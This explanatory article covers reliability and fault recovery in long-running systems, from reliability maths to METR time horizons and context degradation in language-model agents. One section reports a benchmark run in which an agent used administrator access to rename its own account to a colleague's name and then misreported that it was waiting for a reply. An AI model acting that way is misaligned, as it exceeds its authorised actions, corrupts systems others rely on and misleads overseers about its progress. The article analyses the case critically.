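# Robustness, fault recovery and continual learning in long-running autonomous systems

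## What long-running systems are and how they go wrong

A long-running autonomous system is a machine or program that works towards a goal for hours, days or years without a person checking each action. Examples include spacecraft and the servers that run large websites. In the last few years, companies and researchers have also begun to give long tasks to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, by connecting them to software that can browse the web, run programs and send messages. Given enough time, any such system will have to deal with broken parts, changes in its surroundings and the results of its own mistakes. Reliability engineers have studied equipment failures for decades, and designers of distributed systems (programs spread over many computers) have long assumed that some of those computers will be down at any moment. Machine learning adds systems whose behaviour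 can change with experience, which creates new ways to adapt and to fail.

The examples differ in how much outside help they can get. Nobody can visit a deep space probe to replace a part, so spare parts and the means of switching to them have to be on board at launch. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference for the field's vocabulary, calls such hardware a closed system, meaning one where removing a fault is impractical. In a server fleet, technicians and scripts routinely replace failed machines, and the service can keep running after every original computer is gone. A language-model agent may run for only twenty minutes, but it composes each action as it goes, so nobody can review the full list of actions beforehand.

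*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, defines "always-on" by persistence, meaning that what the agent does now depends on what it stored earlier. The agent doesn't have to run continuously. A coding assistant that works for ten minutes each morning and keeps notes on a project for months fits the definition, because a wrong note from March can cause mistakes in June. An agent that resets after every task cannot fail in that way, but it also cannot remember anything useful from earlier tasks.

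### The parts of a language-model agent

In this field, an agent is a model together with the software, called the harness, that lets it act repeatedly towards a goal. The harness runs in a loop. In each round, it assembles a text for the model to read, and the model generates a reply. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text for the next round. The harness also controls when the loop ends. A session is the work done from when the harness starts a new text until it discards that text.

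| Part | What it is | What remains after the session |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces and that fix how the network responds | All of them, unchanged unless somebody trains the model again |
| Context | The text the model can read at a given step, including its record of earlier steps | Nothing, unless the harness saves a copy or a summary |
| Stored memory | Files or a database outside the model, from which the harness can copy passages into the context | Whatever the agent wrote there, true or false |
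| Tools | Programs the agent can call, such as a browser, a terminal or a payment service | The programs, often the login details, and any lasting effect the agent had through them |
| Harness | The software that builds the input, runs the tools, stores state and stops the run | Its code, and any task lists and permissions it wrote to disk |

An agent with fixed weights can carry what it learns from one day to the next only through something written outside the model. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes one example, OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people run on their own machines. It keeps the agent's identity and memory in ordinary text files in the agent's workspace. One file sets out the agent's personality, values and style of communication, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. Editing that file changes how the agent behaves in later sessions, even though the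 weights stay the same.

Ding and colleagues define persistent state to include stored memory, lists of open tasks, permissions, login credentials and commitments to outside parties. In one of their examples, a saved credential keeps granting access after the user meant it to lapse. In another, a summary from months ago overrides fresh evidence because the memory search ranks it higher. Checking the current instructions catches neither problem, because the defect was already in storage when the session began.

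### The agent that renamed its own account

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a test for agents set in an imaginary software start-up. It has 175 office and programming tasks, working copies of the usual internal websites, a chat program, and simulated co-workers whose replies come from a second language model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells one run from its released log.

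The agent was asked to message a colleague, Alex Turner, on the company chat to find out where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It had an administrator's login for the chat, and it used the user administration page to change the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the repository not copied and the account still under the wrong name.

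Xu and colleagues mention what appears to be the same run, though in their short account the agent renamed "another user". They classify it as "deceiving oneself" and explain it as a fake shortcut around the hard part of a task. A log can show that the agent failed to find the right person and renamed an account to match, but not that it deceived itself.

Whether this was a long run depends on what one counts. Wang and colleagues count 98 actions by the agent, 22 minutes of clock time and only two changes to anything outside it, the renamed account and the misdirected message. Those two changes did the damage, but in a count of steps they weigh no more than any two of the 81 turns of waiting. Other tests are long in other ways. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), although each decision is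 simple. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, has fixed time budgets of up to eight hours. An agent can also run over many sessions, with only a few minutes of work in each.

The length of a run can also differ from the length of the task. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long log is often a sign of repeated failure. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and averaged about 27 steps. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 40 steps and completed 11.4%, and when the researchers read its runs they found it looping or wandering about the environment. GPT-4o averaged under 15 steps and completed 8.6%, apparently because it gave up early on tasks beyond its ability. All three models are now old and their scores are only of historical interest, but run length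 still depends on how the agent fails as well as on the task. The time a skilled person would need is a separate measure, which describes how demanding the task is regardless of how long the agent runs.

Wang and colleagues therefore call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends, across repeated interactions, on keeping state, maintaining dependencies between steps, or recovering. They set no threshold in steps or hours.

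### From fault to error to failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with when one can justifiably trust a computer system, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, terms that people often use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is an incorrect part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

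The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at any step. A fault, such as a bug in code that no input has yet reached, may lie dormant for years and becomes active only when it produces an error. An error may stay latent, or undetected. It may also do no harm, because a redundant component compensates for it or because the system overwrites the bad value or never needs it. An error that reaches the system's boundary causes a failure. Components depend on one another, so the failure of one is an external fault for the next, and the chain starts again.

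In the story of the renamed account, the fault is the decision to change a name instead of searching the directory for Alex Turner. That decision left two errors, a false identity in the chat system's user directory and a false record in the agent's context that Alex had received a question that had gone to someone else. The visible failure is the final state, with no repository and no server.

The labels are harder to apply than that suggests. Wang and colleagues read the task as ruling out any change to the user directory, and on that reading the renaming was itself a failure, well before the run ended. It was also a potential fault for everyone else in the company, since a message meant for Alex could now go to the wrong account. The fault behind the renaming could be the agent's decision, but it could also be the administrator rights somebody gave the agent for a task that needed none,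 or the harness letting it wait for 81 turns. Avižienis and colleagues observe that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several coexisting faults. Investigators choose which one to name based partly on which one somebody can fix.

The distinctions matter because the fault, the error and the consequences each need a different response. Removing the fault means changing how the model chooses, or taking away the administrator login. Catching the error means noticing that the account name and the message recipient were wrong. Two observations in the log showed this, but the agent acted on neither. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of other systems, and the same pattern appeared in most of them. Repairing the consequences is a separate task, because restoring the agent to an earlier state would leave the account renamed.

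### Five attributes, and how they conflict

"Dependable" covers several properties. Avižienis and colleagues list five:

- Availability is readiness for correct service.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service; as a number, it is the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.
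- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

Availability and reliability need separate measurements. A server that crashes once an hour and recovers within a second is available more than 99.9% of the time, but a ten-hour calculation that cannot survive a restart will never finish on it.

These attributes can also conflict, and Avižienis and colleagues give availability and safety as an example. A lift that halts whenever two sensors disagree is safer but more often out of order. Stopping is an easy way to make a system safe when standing still is harmless, as it is for a lift but not for an aircraft in flight. Agents with wide permissions face a similar conflict between maintainability and integrity, because the same login that would let an agent repair a broken user directory let this one corrupt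 it.

Wang and colleagues formalise the conflict for agents by defining a task specification as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*). *G* is the condition the final state must satisfy, *I* is the set of conditions that must hold throughout the run, *A* is the set of authorised actions and *B* is the budget of time or money. A run completes the task if *G* holds at the end. It completes the task within policy if it also takes only actions in *A* and never violates a condition in *I*. A third outcome is safe termination, in which the agent gives up or calls for help in a way the specification allows.

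Suppose the agent had looked for Alex Turner, found no such account and reported that. *G* would be false, with no server running, but the run would count as safe under a specification that permits this kind of stop. If runs were scored only on completion, it would score as low as the real run, which neither completed the task nor stopped safely. Under the 2004 definitions, the renaming was a breach of integrity but hardly a catastrophe, so "safety failure" would be a strong term for it. Wang and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, to cover staying within policy or stopping properly, and in that sense the real run was unsafe.

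### Requirements need a stated service and stated conditions

Failure means a departure from correct service, so judging whether a system has failed, or whether it is robust or reliable, requires knowing what it was supposed to do. Avižienis and colleagues say a specification should state how frequent and how severe failures may be, for which classes of fault and in which environment. The class of fault matters because a probe that tolerates the failure of any single processor may still fail from a bug that all its processors share. They also note that some systems do not need every attribute.

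Availability requirements can also be too strict. The planned replacement for the ageing American air traffic control system was originally allowed no more than 3 seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 raised the limit to 5 minutes. Avižienis and colleagues cite the original limit as an example of an unjustifiably high requirement, the kind that raises costs and can make a project fail. The replacement project ended in complete development failure and wasted 1.5 billion dollars.

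A specification can be faulty too. A system may meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, who often discover what was left out only after it has caused damage. Such omissions are likely with language-model agents because their instructions are usually a few sentences of ordinary English. A task in TheAgentCompany comes with a description, a list of milestones and a program that checks them, but not normally a list of authorised actions. The statement that the user directory was out of bounds comes from Wang and colleagues, and few people would disagree with it. But the renamed account affects a score computed from milestones only if one of the milestones covers it.

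An early attempt to describe what self-managing systems should do came from IBM, which published a manifesto in October 2001 warning that software had become too complex for people to administer. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) recounts the manifesto's concern about programs with tens of millions of lines of code that needed skilled staff to install, configure, tune and maintain them. The proposed remedy was autonomic computing, in which administrators set high-level objectives and the systems manage themselves. Huebscher and McCann's survey explains that the name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts breathing and digestion without conscious attention.

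InformIT's *Introducing Autonomic Computing* lists IBM's four properties of an autonomic system: self-configuring, self-healing, self-optimising and self-protecting. Self-healing meant that computers would diagnose and fix their own problems, from software bugs to hardware breakdowns. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this was above all a programme for maintainability, intended to automate work that administrators had done by hand. The four properties are aims. To make "self-healing" a requirement that a system could pass or fail, someone still has to specify which faults it must repair, how fast, and what has to keep working in the meantime. They also have to specify which changes the system may make on its own authority, since the agent in the simulated company removed an obstacle without help too.

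## Reliability: how the chance of failure depends on running time

A ten-minute job and a year of continuous service make very different demands on the same machine, so a failure probability means little without a running time. Reliability engineers describe the link with the survival function, *S*(*t*), which is the probability that a system has worked without failure up to time *t*. The curve starts at 1 and can only go down. The hazard rate, *h*(*t*), is the rate of failure at time *t* among the systems that have lasted that long:

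*h*(*t*) = −*S*′(*t*) / *S*(*t*)

Here *S*′(*t*) is the slope of the survival curve. Few people die at the age of 105, because few people get there, but the hazard rate at 105 is very high. The mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average running time before a failure, and it equals the area under the survival curve:

MTTF = ∫ *S*(*t*) d*t*, from zero to infinity

In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant, *λ*. Then *S*(*t*) = exp(−*λt*) and the MTTF is 1/*λ*. A server with a hazard rate of 1% per hour has an MTTF of 100 hours. It has a 90% chance of completing a ten-hour job, but only a 37% chance of reaching 100 hours. Most such servers fail before the MTTF because a few long-lived ones raise the average. The constant-hazard model is also memoryless, meaning that a server that has run for 500 hours is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one.

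Real equipment is often not like that. The Weibull curve, a standard extension, has a second parameter:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ)

The scale *s* stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape *k* determines how the hazard rate changes over time. The rate is constant when *k* = 1, falls when *k* is below 1, as in a batch of parts where the defective ones break early, and rises when *k* is above 1, as in parts that wear out.

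### Repair and availability

The mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until service is back. Over a long period, the share of time in which the system works is its availability:

*A* = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

If a system runs for 100 hours before failing and takes 1 hour to repair, its availability is 100/101, or 99.0%. Halving the repair time raises this to 100/100.5, or 99.5%. Doubling the time to failure instead gives 200/201, also 99.5%, because availability depends only on the ratio of the two times. Engineers often find it easier to make a restart twice as fast than to remove half the causes of crashes.

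A ten-hour calculation that must start over after a restart finishes on the first attempt only if the system runs for ten hours without failing. Doubling the mean time to failure (MTTF) raises the chance of this from 90% to 95%, while halving the repair time leaves it at 90%.

Repair does extend the time to failure when a spare can carry the load. Suppose two of these servers run together, either can provide the service alone, and a technician repairs a broken one in an hour on average. Service stops only if the second server fails while the first is still down. Without repair, the pair would last 150 hours on average. With repair, the mean time until both are down is (3*λ* + *μ*)/(2*λ*²), where *μ* is the repair rate of one per hour, which gives 5,150 hours. The calculation assumes that the servers fail independently and that somebody notices the first failure at once. The spare helps very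 little if a bug present in both servers takes them down together.

### How step errors compound

For a language-model agent, running time is often best measured in steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and a task needs 100 correct steps in a row, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent also notices and repairs 90% of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, and the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The number of steps at which the agent has an even chance of success rises from 69 to 693. In this example, repairing 90% of errors has the same effect as cutting the error rate at each step to a tenth.

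The arithmetic assumes that every step is essential, errors are independent and repairs are complete. None of these assumptions is exactly true. Many steps in a real task don't matter, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. But one error can make the next more likely. The agent that renamed its own account, for example, spent 81 turns waiting because of one false belief. And an agent can repair an error only if it notices that something is wrong.

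Steps are a poor unit for comparing different tasks or agents, because one agent may take twenty steps to write a program that another writes in one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which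 the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that an agent's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can complete, not how long it can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person ten hours in two or three. Combining small jobs doesn't make a longer task, since METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon isn't meant to measure whether an agent could monitor a server for a month.

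Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first analysis, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 about 4 hours 49 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had expected the best model to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she called that forecast much too conservative.

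These figures are imprecise. METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and Cotra reports a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

### Why METR distrusts readings above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to estimate the point where success falls to 50%, and it had few such tasks left for the strongest models. According to METR's progress report for February 2026, most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR had enlarged the suite in January with Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), but Cotra notes that very long tasks were still scarce and that the human times for them were more often guessed than measured.

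With so few failures to fit, the result depends increasingly on the statistician's modelling choices. METR's note of March 2026 reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier language models. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with that uncertainty included. The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon estimate, because doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

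A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty grows steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

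The 16-hour limit comes from that set of tasks. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

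Agents working inside a company can also fall well short of their benchmark horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours the figure was 35%. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are the company's estimates of its own work, but they come from tasks that somebody needed done, and they suggest that the task length at which agents succeed half the time is well below 12 hours.

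### The case for a constant hazard rate, and Ord's retreat from it

METR's curve falls as tasks get longer, much as a survival curve falls with age. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

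If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which is close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any one failure makes the whole task fail, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The model fit people less well. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

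In January 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves, which let the hazard rate rise or fall, to METR's results. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for people. Ord gave up his hypothesis the following month, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better. Most of the shape values clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed from older to newer models. Newer models had improved through the scale parameter, meaning that the hazard rate had dropped by the same proportion at every point of a task.

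That agrees with METR's early finding that the 50% and 80% horizons double at almost the same pace, in 212 and 213 days. Halving the hazard rate at all times doubles every horizon only if the hazard rate is constant, although Ord says in the web edition of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that it does so for any survival curve. On a Weibull curve with shape 0.6, halving the hazard rate multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2. If Hamilton's curves are right, doubling the horizon therefore takes a cut of about a third in the hazard rate, rather than the half that Ord's essay implies.

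### Easy tasks, hard tasks and repeated runs

A falling curve of this kind can also arise when no task becomes safer as the agent works through it. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 5% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance. The agent then succeeds on 95% of the easy one-hour tasks and 50% of the hard ones, or 72.5% overall. Among two-hour tasks, it succeeds on 57.6%. If these averages are read as one survival curve, 27.5% of attempts appear to fail in the first hour, 20.5% of the remainder in the second, and about 5% of the remainder in the eleventh. The hazard rate seems to fall because nearly all the long tasks that succeed are easy ones.

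Demographers have known about this effect for decades, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his 2025 paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) works out how far it undermines the evidence for a declining hazard rate. If the fitted Weibull curve has a shape of 0.6, the shape within each task could be 0.6 or any higher value, so the hazard rate within a task could be constant or even rise steeply. In one simulation, the fitted shape was 0.53 even though every task had a constant hazard rate. Better data of the same kind cannot determine the shape within each task, because each task in METR's suite has only one length.

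METR's data leave little doubt that tasks of similar length differ in difficulty for a model. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a fair coin toss, all six would have agreed on about 3% of tasks.

Running each task more than once provides the missing information. In the example, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.95² and 0.5², or 57.6%. The chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task is the same, because with constant hazard rates, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. If risk grew during a task, the second hour would be riskier than the first, so the chance of succeeding twice at one hour would equal the chance of succeeding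 once at some length below two hours. If risk shrank, the matching length would be above two hours.

Zhao's formula covers all the cases. Suppose each task has its own difficulty *Z*, and a run succeeds with probability exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)ᵏ). Squaring this gives the probability that two independent runs of the same task both succeed. It also doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as replacing *t* with 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. The pair curve at length *t* therefore equals the single-run curve at length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*, and comparing the two curves gives *k*.

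Zhao applied the method to both public releases of METR's run records, which hold about 42,000 and 24,000 runs and partly overlap. No model's 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard rate in any of the main analyses. For the five strongest models in the older release, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals indicated a rising one. GPT-5 succeeded in both of two runs on tasks of a given length about as often as it succeeded in a single run on tasks 1.23 times as long. If the hazard rate were constant, those tasks would be twice as long. These figures come from pairs of runs that METR launched at different times, because a shared technical problem could make runs from one batch succeed or fail together and make the hazard rate falsely appear to rise.

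The results from the newer release are less clear. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs from different batches, and three of those five showed a rising rate. When Zhao counted all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten models showed a rising rate.

Zhao's objection to inferring a decline from the horizon curve seems mathematically decisive to me, but the evidence for a rise is much weaker.

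Zhao's analysis assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, that the success curve has a particular mathematical form, and that METR's decisions to rerun tasks were unrelated to the results. It also treats a two-hour task as a longer version of a one-hour task. If two-hour tasks are more than twice as hard for an agent, the same pattern would appear without any change in risk during a run. Zhao acknowledges this and proposes testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths. AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code. Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results, but an independent replication would help.

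The answer matters for deciding when to step in. A fresh start from a good checkpoint lowers the risk if the hazard rate rises during a task, for instance because errors build up in the context, but has no effect on the risk if the rate is constant. Even when the rate is constant within each task, an operator could see risk fall over time without the agent becoming more reliable, because a task that has gone well for longer is more likely to be an easy one. In the example, this probability is 96% after five hours.

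### From an even chance to 99%

Few people would trust a system with payroll if it succeeded only half the time, so the table shows the horizons that three survival curves imply at other success rates for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The log-logistic curve is the type METR fits. Its slope here is 0.8, a value Zhao uses for illustration.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of success on a 40-hour task |
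|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3 h 13 min | 8.7 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 31 seconds | 20% |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 1 h 46 min | 1.9 minutes | 25% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves give 80% horizons only a quarter of an hour apart, and METR's data are hardly enough to distinguish the curves. Their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost four, and the constant-hazard horizon is 17 times the Weibull one. Ord reports a larger gap for the curves that Hamilton fitted to the real data, where the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

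METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could overwhelm the result, since even a perfect agent would fail them. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. Even if they do, the trend gives only the rate of growth, not the starting point, which could be half a minute or nearly nine minutes.

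These figures are also averages over a mixed set of tasks. In the earlier example, the 99% horizon is about 12 minutes for the easy tasks and 52 seconds for the hard ones. A company that gives an agent the same kind of job every day would learn more from a few hundred trials of that job than from any of the three curves.

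## Gradual degradation: faults that build up as a system runs

Some systems perform worse as their running time or workload grows, even if no part breaks and their surroundings stay the same. A program may fail to release memory it no longer needs, a clock may drift, or an agent's context may fill up with its own mistakes. If such a problem takes four days to develop, it cannot be found in trials that each begin from a fresh start.

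Gradual degradation depends on how long a system has been running, unlike sudden faults, such as a dead disk, or changes in the world, such as a new page layout on a website. An operator can test for it by starting a fresh copy beside the old one and giving both the same work. If only the old copy does badly, the cause is probably something it has accumulated. For agents that keep stored memory, a new session that reads the old notes doesn't count as a fresh copy.

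In the terminology of dependable computing, the fault is often present from the start, and errors build up as the system runs. For example, a memory leak can come from one faulty line of code that fails to release some memory each time it runs.

### Software ageing and planned restarts

Engineers call this kind of decline software ageing. For example, a program that has 8,000 megabytes of spare memory and leaks 50 an hour will run out after 160 hours. Restarting it frees the memory, so operators often schedule restarts for times when an interruption does little harm. Yennun Huang and colleagues named this practice software rejuvenation in 1995. The restarts must be frequent enough to prevent the program from running out of memory, and a weekly restart would be eight hours too late in this example.

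Planned restarts can also do harm. For example, a server whose survival follows a Weibull curve with a scale of 200 hours has a 37% chance of running for 200 hours without failure if it is never restarted. If each restart makes the server as good as new, the effect of restarting every 50 hours depends on the curve's shape. With a shape of 2, the hazard rate rises over time, and restarts increase the chance to 78%. With a shape of 1, restarts make no difference. With a shape of 0.6, they reduce the chance to 18%, because each restart brings back the risky early period.

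### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for about 100 hours. It counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. The number 0.1 has infinitely many digits in binary, just as one third does in decimal. The computer cut it off to fit a 24-bit register, which made the stored value too small by about 0.000000095.

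Over 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths of a second, and that error adds up to 0.34 seconds. The radar software used the time to predict where a tracked object would appear next, and it searched only there. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in 0.34 seconds. Subtracting one time from another would normally have cancelled most of the error, but programmers had corrected the conversion in only some parts of the program.

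After eight hours, the same error would have been less than 0.03 seconds, and the system would have passed a short test. The error grew between the eighth hour and the hundredth without anything breaking. Restarting the computer would have reset the count, and therefore the error, to zero.

### How errors in the context cause further errors

A language model accumulates context as it runs, rather than leaks or clock drift of this kind. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the effect of a growing context with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The context contained a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model correctly updated its own previous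 total, so one mistake did not make every later turn wrong.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the run went on.

The drop in accuracy could have come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even with an error-free history, so length caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They attribute this to the fact that much of training teaches a model to continue a text in the most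 likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

They then looked at what might prevent it:

- **Larger models** coped with length but not with errors. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, and got worse as it filled with errors.
- **Reasoning before answering** removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to do it. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. Merely prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove it.
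- **Self-checking** had mixed results. Gemma 3 models told to verify the previous total did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.
- **A shorter context**, holding only the most recent turns, helped Gemma 3 12B considerably. The task suits this remedy because the next total depends only on the last one and the new number.

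The researchers also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests and judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These judgments are subjective, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it still lacks the same piece of information. The controlled experiment is much better evidence of a causal effect, though it tested a narrower task.

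### Counting errors and processing errors

An error can also persist without causing any new mistake. If a total is wrong by 10, every later total will be wrong by 10 even if the model does each addition correctly. The scoring in the running-total experiment is designed to exclude these carried-over errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured them separately by giving Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

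In 20 runs on each of two computers, the count was never wrong. Errors in copying and adding stayed below 0.5% per step on the first computer, with no clear rise. The error rate for recognising duplicates, however, rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. The late errors were mostly missed repeats of codes from 150 or more records earlier and false reports that a new code was a duplicate. Repeats from 5 or 40 records earlier did not become harder to recognise.

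The model also lost count in all 20 runs on both computers when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, though its copying and adding hardly changed. In a separate test, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers, and the model carried the false value forward in every run. Restating the true count before each later record corrected the model's count within two steps.

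A stricter test combined the irrelevant text with these repeated reminders over 200 records. The model lost count in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with them. Neutral text of the same length as the reminders did not help. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less dependable. In 5 of 15 runs the model never returned to the true count, and in another 4 it recovered but later lost count again.

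Many agents use software that adds instructions or retrieved memories to the context before each step. In this experiment, even text meant to help, such as the rules or a list of codes already seen, disrupted the count. The experiment used one small model and a trivial counting task, and the reminders came from a program that always had the correct count.

### Does the risk of error accelerate?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) is a much broader study of 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of task. The tasks were updating account balances, following a variable through many assignments, editing a string, and following a hidden chain by calling a tool to reveal each link. They had up to 32 dependent steps. A geometric curve, which corresponds to a constant chance of error at each step, fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

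Mittal nevertheless claims that the hazard rate accelerates during a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The drop doesn't establish this, because Mittal also reports that agents rarely recover after their first error, and lasting errors lower accuracy over time even if the hazard rate is constant. For example, if an agent has a constant 5% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, its average accuracy over a 15-step run falls from 86% in the first third to 51% in the last.

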